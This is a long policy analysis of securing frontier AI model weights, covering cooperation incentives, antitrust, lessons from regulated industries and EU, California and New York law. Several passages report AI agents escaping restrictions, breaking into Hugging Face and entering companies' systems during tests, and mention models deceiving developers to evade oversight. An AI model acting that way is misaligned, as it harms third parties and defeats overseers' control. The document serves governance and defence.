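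Two other assumptions matter more when the danger is theft. The model assumes that a careless winner suffers as much as everyone else from the disaster it causes. A company whose weights are stolen may escape most of the harm, so the model probably overstates how careful companies would be. But the model also assumes that cutting precautions never helps a rival. Poor security can let a rival steal the weights, so a company that hates to lose has a good reason to protect them from its closest competitor.

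The model also has no regulator. A reader proposed adding one in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, which also includes the objection that teams may need some safety just to build a system that works. OpenAI's two pauses this year are a further reason to doubt that companies skip every precaution they can, but both came after its AI models had escaped their restrictions, so they are weak evidence of what a company does before anything has gone wrong.

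The result about information concerns how capable each team is, so it is not an argument against security audits. An auditor who confirms that only 40 people can read a company's weights tells competitors nothing about its progress. If the model is roughly right, companies should be open about their safeguards and more careful about announcing how close they are to the next advance. They now do nearly the opposite, publishing test scores with every launch and little about how they protect their weights. Armstrong and colleagues also caution that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

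### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not doing so. By cooperation they mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety and security, which companies can do while still competing on everything else.

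The earlier figures show how this works for two companies. The amounts are in millions of dollars, before any penalty, and are measured against the case where neither company follows the rule.

| | B follows the rule | B ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | A gains 50, B gains 50 | A loses 300, B gains 350 |
| **A ignores the rule** | A gains 350, B loses 300 | Neither gains |

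Developer A is $300 million better off ignoring the rule, whatever Developer B does. B is in the same position, so both ignore it and lose the $50 million each could have had if both had followed it. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the penalty has to be $600 million to offset the $300 million gain from ignoring the rule.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. The examples here apply them to security.

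| Factor | Meaning | An example in security |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | Independent auditors confirm that competitors have the agreed controls |
| Shared upside | Cooperation by all is worth more | Companies share the cost of developing secure chips |
| Low exposure | A company loses less if it cooperates alone | A commitment lapses if competitors do not match it within six months |
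| Low advantage | A company gains less by letting the others cooperate alone | Government buyers refuse to deal with companies that fail an audit |
| Shared downside | The outcome is worse if nobody cooperates | Officials promise much stricter rules after a major theft |

Trust alone would not help in the two-company example, because A would do better by ignoring the rule even if it were certain that B would obey. If government buyers removed the $350 million advantage, it would make sense for A to follow the rule if it thought B was at least 86 per cent likely to follow it too. If A also stood to lose only $50 million by complying alone, a 50 per cent likelihood would be enough. This suggests changing the payoffs first, and relying on trust once less of it is needed.

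Askell and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their analysis. Being first may not bring much advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, strengthens that point. Companies can also cooperate to varying degrees, break a commitment without meaning to, or disagree about whether someone has broken it. If an engineer forgets about a spare copy of the weights, the company has broken its commitment, and competitors who find out may not believe it was an accident.

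Cooperation is usually easier when the same companies meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the others' past behaviour. A single-round game therefore understates the chances of cooperation. But if AI advances so fast that one company could soon gain a lasting lead, there may be few rounds left in which to punish anyone. The game also has only two players, while the real industry has more, some of them in countries whose governments are rivals.

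### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that want to agree on a common rule have to consider US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", but acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.

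The essay appeared on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied favourably in public that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give customers less for their money.

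The plaintiffs will have to show that the replies amounted to an agreement, not just that four executives held the same opinion. Their complaint is about a private deal, and many people who want AI to slow down would share it. They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than permission to talk. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had tried to pass an exemption as part of that bill.

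Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a federal antitrust agency, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He worried that new rules would keep smaller competitors out while the exemption let the large companies stop competing with one another. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead, whatever the company's motives.

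In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about the issue. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Guidance is easier to withdraw than a law if it turns out badly. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out, and another wanted binding regulation instead of any private arrangement.

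Another expert objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence. A developer that agreed to slow down because fast progress is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

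Most security measures carry less antitrust risk, because companies that exchange the addresses of attackers or adopt a common standard for encrypting weights are not agreeing to sell less or charge more. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The difficult cases are measures such as a shared limit on training speed, or a promise that nobody will release a model until all have reached a certain security level. Fear of a lawsuit can discourage companies from taking even the low-risk measures, so prompt guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help. The two agencies are already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and could include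 it there.

### Whether the market already rewards security

Some people think companies have enough reason to protect their models without penalties or agreements. They believe that L in the inequality is much larger than $200 million. If L were $500 million or more, the company in the example would comply without any threat.

The best reason to think that competition encourages developers to invest in security is that they fear losing their secrets. Karpf notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company with such hopes has a great deal to lose if a competitor gets its model. Developers have been hiring guards and former intelligence officers, which suggests that they know this.

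Developers' fear of losing business to theft protects the public less well against spies than against competitors. A competitor that steals a model will probably sell something based on it and take customers from the developer. An intelligence agency may quietly use the model for hacking and sell nothing, so the developer loses little business and may never learn of the theft. The developer can therefore have little business reason to prevent the thefts that harm others most. Outside estimates fit this pattern, putting the leading companies at or just below SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Higher levels also take years to build, which could explain the estimates more simply.

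Customers can punish a company only for weaknesses they know about. Askell and colleagues accept that buyers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one, but they doubt that buyers of AI can judge it. Customers have an obvious reason to leave if their private data leaks, but they may not notice if someone steals the model's weights, and may even find a cheaper service based on the copy. Protecting customers' data requires some of the same controls as protecting weights, so pressure to protect data will also improve weight security a little.

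Insurers can examine a developer's security more closely than customers can, and they can charge careless companies more. But they base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If the law does not require a developer to compensate people harmed by the use of a stolen model, the developer's liability insurance will not pay them, and the premium will not reflect that harm. Insurance would become much more useful if courts or legislators made developers liable.

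Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread because they attract people. He asks new recruits who say they chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see, but less likely to work for weight security, which companies have good reasons to keep secret. Amodei also benefits if people believe that a leading company can improve the others by example. Even so, he calls the race to the bottom "very real" and asks for a law requiring risk assessments and audits.

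## How other dangerous industries enforce security

Amodei wants a law requiring audits, but such a law is useful only if someone can write sensible requirements, check whether companies meet them, and act when they don't. US regulators and industry bodies have tried to do this for decades in nuclear power, chemicals, health care and other fields. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examines how well they have done and what AI developers and officials could learn from them.

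Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in US industries (they count seven, but their overview lists eight), read the research on them, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few interviewees worked at AI developers, and some officials were reluctant to talk during a change of administration. A more serious limit is that there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, so the researchers could not say which kind of regime produces the best security. The breakdowns they describe are better evidence than their ratings of what might work for AI.

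| Industry | Who runs the regime | What it protects | What a company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactors and nuclear material | Its licence to operate |
| Chemicals, until July 2023 | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Dangerous chemicals | Money, or time spent on ordered repairs |
| Electricity | NERC, an industry body, with a federal regulator | The power grid | Money, through fines |
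| Health care | Office for Civil Rights in the health department | Patients' records | Money and reputation |
| Payment cards | A council set up by the industry | Card data | Its certification |
| Defence contracting | Department of Defense | Classified and other sensitive information | Its contracts |
| Government cloud services | FedRAMP, a federal programme | Government data | Its permission to serve agencies |

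These regimes exist for three reasons, all of which apply to AI. Electricity and card payments have security rules because one careless company can harm all the others. Similarly, a thief can pick the least secure of several similar AI developers. Chemical plants and reactors have them because an accident or attack can harm people who have no dealings with the owner, and outsiders may also suffer most from the theft of an AI model. The defence and cloud rules let the government share its data with private companies safely, and federal agencies already use AI models.

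### A body with the power and staff to act

Every regime in the study had a body in charge, a set of requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. When any of these was weak, companies complied less.

The electricity industry had an oversight body for decades before that body could penalise companies that broke the rules. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry created NERC to oversee them, but some companies did not fully comply. NERC asked for stronger powers, and Congress granted them in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. A utility that had paid for reliability could still lose power because of a careless neighbour, so it had reason to want rules that bound everyone.

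Security rules for US chemical plants went from binding to voluntary in 2023. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme began in 2007 and by 2023 covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of some 45,000. Each had to write a security plan, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but a senator blocked the bill and the legal authority expired two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

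Plant owners most regret losing staff vetting. GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, says that CISA had been continuously checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies cannot do this check themselves because they cannot see the list. The service cost about $500,000 a year, or a dollar a person. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but CISA disagreed. By then CISA had far fewer people to run one, as its active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year.

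AI developers have a similar problem because they cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign agency. A law that required thorough vetting would have to provide a government service to do it, and Congress would have to keep that service running.

In health care, the regulator kept its legal powers but lacked staff. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of its investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was down to 60 at one point. Complaints rose by 306 per cent over the same period, according to the trade publication HIPAA Journal, so each investigator had almost six times as many to handle (4.06 ÷ 0.7 = 5.8). Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) reports that the regulator's director told the inspectors that requests for more money had failed.

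### Checks that look in the right place

Health data audits also missed most of what they should have covered. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed them in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*. The Office for Civil Rights completed 207 audits in 2016 and 2017, all by reviewing documents remotely. They covered at most 8 of 180 requirements, and none of the physical or technical protections that keep intruders out. The office found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three follow-up reviews, and by mid-2024 it had done no further audits. According to HHS OIG, the office has since carried out its recommendation to check physical and technical protections.

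Companies in the payment-card industry use automated scanners to look for weaknesses in their networks. Independent researchers tested these scanners and found that some missed publicly known flaws, so companies could get a certificate while serious weaknesses remained. An AI regulator that relied on automated tests would have to test the tools too, for instance by planting a known flaw and checking whether the tools detect it.

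The Department of Defense originally let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some contractors did not require a second proof of identity at login and protected sensitive information poorly. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied, but no one can tell which from a signed declaration. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. There is good reason to doubt AI developers' own accounts of their security too, since even honest developers may misunderstand the rules.

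### Penalties that lead to repairs

A nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke. The commission also publishes its enforcement actions. Few penalties available to other regulators are as strong as losing a licence, and Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in general punish sparingly, usually giving a company a deadline to fix the problem and saving fines for serious or repeated failures.

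This works only if a company must fix a weakness even after paying a fine. The health regulator believed that organisations could choose to pay instead, but the inspector general said that a company that had paid still had to comply. The disputed recommendation, to set standards for ensuring that organisations correct problems promptly, was closed in July 2026 without being carried out. The regulator had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. An AI law could prevent this dispute by stating that a fine does not replace the repair and by letting the regulator ask a court to order the repair.

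The regulator still acts. In June, HHS (2026) announced its 20th enforcement action over ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up an organisation's data and demand payment.

### Three ways to write a requirement

| Type | What the rule sets | Example from another industry | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The measure a company must use | Card companies must map how card data moves through their systems | Encrypt every stored copy of the weights and have two people approve each transfer |
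| Outcome-based | The result a company must achieve | Chemical plants had to deter theft by means they chose | Stop a foreign intelligence service from copying or altering the weights |
| Risk-based | How protection rises with danger | Cloud companies need stronger protection for more sensitive government data | Protect a model that can automate AI research more strictly than one that only translates |

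Prescriptive rules are the easiest to check. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to follow because they left little doubt about what was required. Other people they interviewed found such rules too rigid. For example, requiring a fence makes sense for a chemical plant but not for a university campus where one laboratory holds dangerous chemicals. An outcome-based rule would let the university control access to the laboratory's building instead.

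But outcome-based rules require more skill from companies and inspectors. The company has to design its own protection, and an inspector has to decide whether it is good enough. Risk-based rules require similar judgement about the danger. Small health providers, for example, struggled to complete the risk assessments their rules required.

An AI regulator cannot confirm that a developer has prevented theft just by watching, because a theft may go unnoticed. It would do better to prescribe measures that experts already agree on, such as encryption and an inventory of model copies, and use simulated attacks to test protection against attacks by states. The chemical programme similarly combined approaches. It decided which plants to cover based on the amount of dangerous material they held, then let them choose how to meet its 18 standards.

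### Four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues propose three possible compliance regimes for AI, and a fourth option that relies on cooperation. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
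| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government cooperation | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Government standards would need a new act of Congress. A regulator in the Commerce Department would register models, review security plans and inspect developers' sites. Developers would report significant incidents within 72 hours and send a summary of their risks every quarter. Government hackers would test some companies' defences, and employees could report violations confidentially.

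**Authorisation for federal use** would work through the government's buying rules, so it could begin sooner. A developer would hire an accredited assessor, submit a security plan and receive permission to serve agencies for, say, two years. The strictest tier, for secret and top-secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5. The middle tier, which includes law-enforcement data, would require SL4. Since outside estimates put leading developers at or just below SL3, the government would have to grant exceptions or stop using their models for much of its sensitive work. Delays in approving developers could also lead agencies to use models without approval, as some agencies did with cloud services when the cloud programme was slow to approve companies.

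This option has a higher top standard than the government standards, which were rated best for security and would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. But the government standards would cover every high-risk developer, including those that sell nothing to the government.

Industry certification would put developers and security experts on committees that write the rules, accredit auditors and settle disputes. Government officials could attend but not vote. A public register would show which models had passed, and a developer that failed to fix a problem could lose its certificate. Members might follow rules more carefully if they had helped to write them. But they might also write lenient rules, and a developer that disliked the result could stay out. Card networks can enforce certification because shops need to accept cards. An AI consortium would need similar leverage, perhaps from cloud companies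 that refused to rent chips to uncertified developers, though this could lead to an antitrust case.

**Self-regulation with cooperation** would let each company choose its own protection while the government helped with standards, intelligence, testing and staff checks. Standards are needed. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's earlier work on model weights with five existing sets of security guidance and found no detailed standard for several of them, including limits on how fast data can leave. Government testers could also run longer tests than private ones usually do. A CISA team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's systems, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

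OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists voluntary commitments and government testing before release among the existing "building blocks". But even cooperation depends on Congress and public money. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to update a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. The law's long-term renewal was still stuck in the Senate in October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). CISA also lost some of its testers in 2025.

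Other experts have doubts about government measures in general. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The specialists, who answered in early 2025, were not very optimistic that the measures were feasible. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 may have changed some minds since then.

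### Computing tiers and rising fines

Under the government option, the amount of computing used in training would decide how strict the rules were. The unit of computing is the floating point operation, a basic calculation such as a multiplication. The thresholds are illustrative, and the regulator's board would set the real ones.

| Tier | Operations used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
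| 1, high risk | More than 10²⁶ | Plan for attacks by states; undergo regular audits and government attack tests |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Plan how to meet the basic standards; undergo yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Fewer than 10²³ | Register the model; declare that it meets the basic standards |

Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

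A model with 500 billion weights would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens and would fall into Tier 2. Doubling both the weights and the tokens would raise the total to 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations and put the model in Tier 1.

Regulators can check computing use before a model is finished, but computing use becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. If better methods keep halving the computing needed about every eight months, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many. The new model would fall into Tier 2, so its developer would not have to plan for attacks by states. The board could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover some less capable models too. Testing what a model can do would help, although tests come later and a developer may miss an ability.

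A developer that broke the rules would normally have 30 days to fix a critical failure or 90 days to fix a moderate one, and would face fines if it missed the deadline.

| Violation | Example | Suggested fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Late incident report | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to use basic protections | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Wilful negligence | At least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million a day until fixed |

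Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the total fine at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 per cent. For a developer with $2 billion in revenue, the cap would be $40 million, and the fine for a critical violation would reach it after six days. At $30 billion, the cap would be $600 million, reached after 118 days. After that, further delay wouldn't increase the fine, but the regulator could still stop the company from training or releasing models, which may worry a leading developer much more.

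### How far the comparison holds

AI is easier to regulate than most of these industries in one respect, because it has very few leading developers. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, so the regulator can visit hardly any of them. An AI regulator could assign a permanent team to each frontier developer and learn how its systems work. But the regulator may depend on the same few companies for technical knowledge, and its staff may depend on them for future jobs. It may also hesitate to suspend a developer whose models the government uses every day.

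Slow rulemaking is a bigger problem. The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than ten years, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. AI developers may release several models in one year. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) also found that AI was advancing faster than governments make rules. Congress could write lasting duties into law and let a regulator update the technical details, but that would give unelected officials considerable power over an important industry.

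The comparison with nuclear and chemical plants is weakest for theft. Plant operators can count their material and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies a developer's weights leaves the originals in place. Rules for protecting data are a better comparison, although nobody can cancel a stolen model the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. Fines and repairs after a theft will not get the model back, so an AI regulator has more reason to insist on strong protection beforehand.

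These industries also protect things that do not try to get out, unlike the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Nuclear inspectors have little experience containing something that tries to escape, so enforcing AI rules requires people who understand how models behave as well as experts in physical and network security.

Regulators also have no past AI disaster to learn from. Blackouts showed the harm that weak grid rules could cause, and banks could measure their losses from card fraud. Mitch and colleagues could point to little evidence of how poor security at an AI company might cause widespread harm. Officials can still regulate without such evidence, as they did when they created the chemical programme to prevent attacks rather than in response to one. But the lack of evidence makes the right level of spending hard to judge, and it will make success hard to prove.

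The chemical programme shows how easily evidence of security improvements can be lost. In a statement carried by HSToday, CISA said that security at high-risk plants had improved by nearly 60 per cent on average. Three years after the programme ended, GAO asked for its data, but CISA no longer had the data in a form that GAO could readily review. An AI regulator could avoid this by testing every developer before the rules take effect, repeating the same tests each year, and keeping the results where independent auditors can examine them.

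## What present law requires of AI developers

Three laws now set security or safety duties for frontier developers: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three make developers write down how they manage severe risks. They differ much more in how many companies they cover and how large the penalties can be.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

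The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, wherever they are based. Companies whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls "systemic risk", must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research organisation, gives the threshold for these extra duties as 10²⁵ training operations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can also extend the duties to a model below the threshold that it considers dangerous.

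The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties. The details are in the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which companies can choose to sign. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

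The Code's security measures (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu) start with a "Security Goal", in which each company names the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The list must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and "other expected threat actors". A company that expects foreign spies should therefore plan for them, but the Code lets each company judge whether to expect them.

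The company then has to adopt a set of measures or alternatives that achieve the same aims. Many of the measures resemble RAND's recommendations for protecting weights.

| Aim | Measure in the Code | Level at which RAND recommends something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and places that hold weights | SL2 |
| Protect stored and moving files | Encryption with at least 256-bit security | SL2 |
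| Limit direct access | As few people as possible; permissions checked at least every six months | SL3 |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | SL4 |
| Make copying slow | Limits on the rate of output | SL4, with a physical device |
| Find disloyal staff | Periodic integrity tests | SL4 |

A signatory could implement every measure in the table and still be far from SL4, because the Code rarely specifies how strong a measure has to be. For example, it gives no figure for the output limit, which determines whether copying the weights takes minutes or months. It requires outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, and a company with weak security may be a poor judge of that.

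A year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Code listed models among the possible insider threats and called for sandboxes to stop them from copying themselves out.

European rules exempt a model from the security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. It also means that every strong open-weight release reduces the number of models that developers must secure under these rules.

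Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the Security Goal, the measures taken and how those measures compare with outside guidance. The Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance. The AI Office normally gets the Model Report without redactions, while the public may see only a summary. The AI Office can compare these reports to find out which developer has the weakest protection, something outsiders have not been able to do. But a developer may have used the model internally for months before its report is due.

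### The first European inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

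Security was one of the main subjects of the European Commission's request for information from AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company just for not answering.

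OpenAI and Anthropic have since received requests about the break-ins by their models, according to a Euronews report summarised in October in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

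It is disputed whether those powers cover laboratory tests. According to Constantin, lawyers say the Act's exemption for some research puts testing outside the regulator's authority. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models may fall under the Act even if the developer never releases them. This matters because most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Google disclosed a similar failure in September, when it said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test, partly by guessing passwords, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

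The same uncertainty affects incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. A court ruling or a short amendment could settle the point. Until then, a developer has a legal argument for not reporting a failed test.

### California's SB 53

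California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS cites a May 2026 count of three known models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the European threshold of 10²⁵ covers about six times as many models. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so the count relies on estimates, and California's law may cover more than three models.

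Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from being altered or transferred by insiders or outsiders. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promised only passwords and locked doors would comply by providing them. It is also unclear whether "unreleased" covers only models still in the laboratory or also models on public sale whose weights remain secret. A developer that read the word narrowly could leave the weights of the models it sells out of its framework.

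SB 53 is clearer than European law about models that a company uses but has not released. The framework it requires must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. This protects secrets, but it means the public must rely on one state office to notice a problem and act on it.

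When a large developer launches a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can leave out trade secrets and security details if it explains why. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

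The Hugging Face attack shows how high that threshold is. Nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report it to California. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape oversight, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A company that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a frontier model and sold nothing would not count as a large developer, because it would have no revenue. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework and could not be fined under this clause. It might also be an especially attractive target for thieves, because it would have a valuable model and no customers asking about security.

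### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. It cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Lawmakers had already dropped a requirement for outside evaluations after fierce opposition, and CSIS notes that whistleblower protections were also removed. The framework that developers must publish still has to cover protecting models and weights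 from unauthorised access.

New York went further than California in some ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Before a large developer builds, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, it must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services identifying itself and, if it is privately held, its owners. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers also share the cost of administering these disclosures. This funding could help New York avoid some of the problems of the federal health regulator, which lost investigators while complaints multiplied.

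A new office in the department can also write rules, whereas California penalizes developers for breaking their own promises. If the office's authority extends to security, it could turn general language about protecting weights into specific requirements without waiting for lawmakers. This rulemaking power is probably the most important difference between the two state laws, but its effect won't be known until the office issues its first rules.

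| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | AI Office enforcing since 2 August 2026; first inquiries under way | In force since 1 January 2026; first yearly summary of incidents due in 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the AI Office | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
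| Weights and unreleased models | Adequate cybersecurity; the Code lists measures for unreleased weights | Describe how the company secures unreleased weights, and follow that description | Security measures in the published framework |
| Disclosure | Model Report to the AI Office; summary for the public where necessary | Framework and launch reports for the public; internal-use summaries for the state | Framework for the public; ownership statement for the state |
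| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### Washington against the states

The federal government has no comparable law, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. CSIS describes three attempts. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years, then dropped the idea. That December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House (2026) recommended that Congress pass a national law that would bar states from regulating AI development.

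The order does not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because that would require a court ruling or an act of Congress. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

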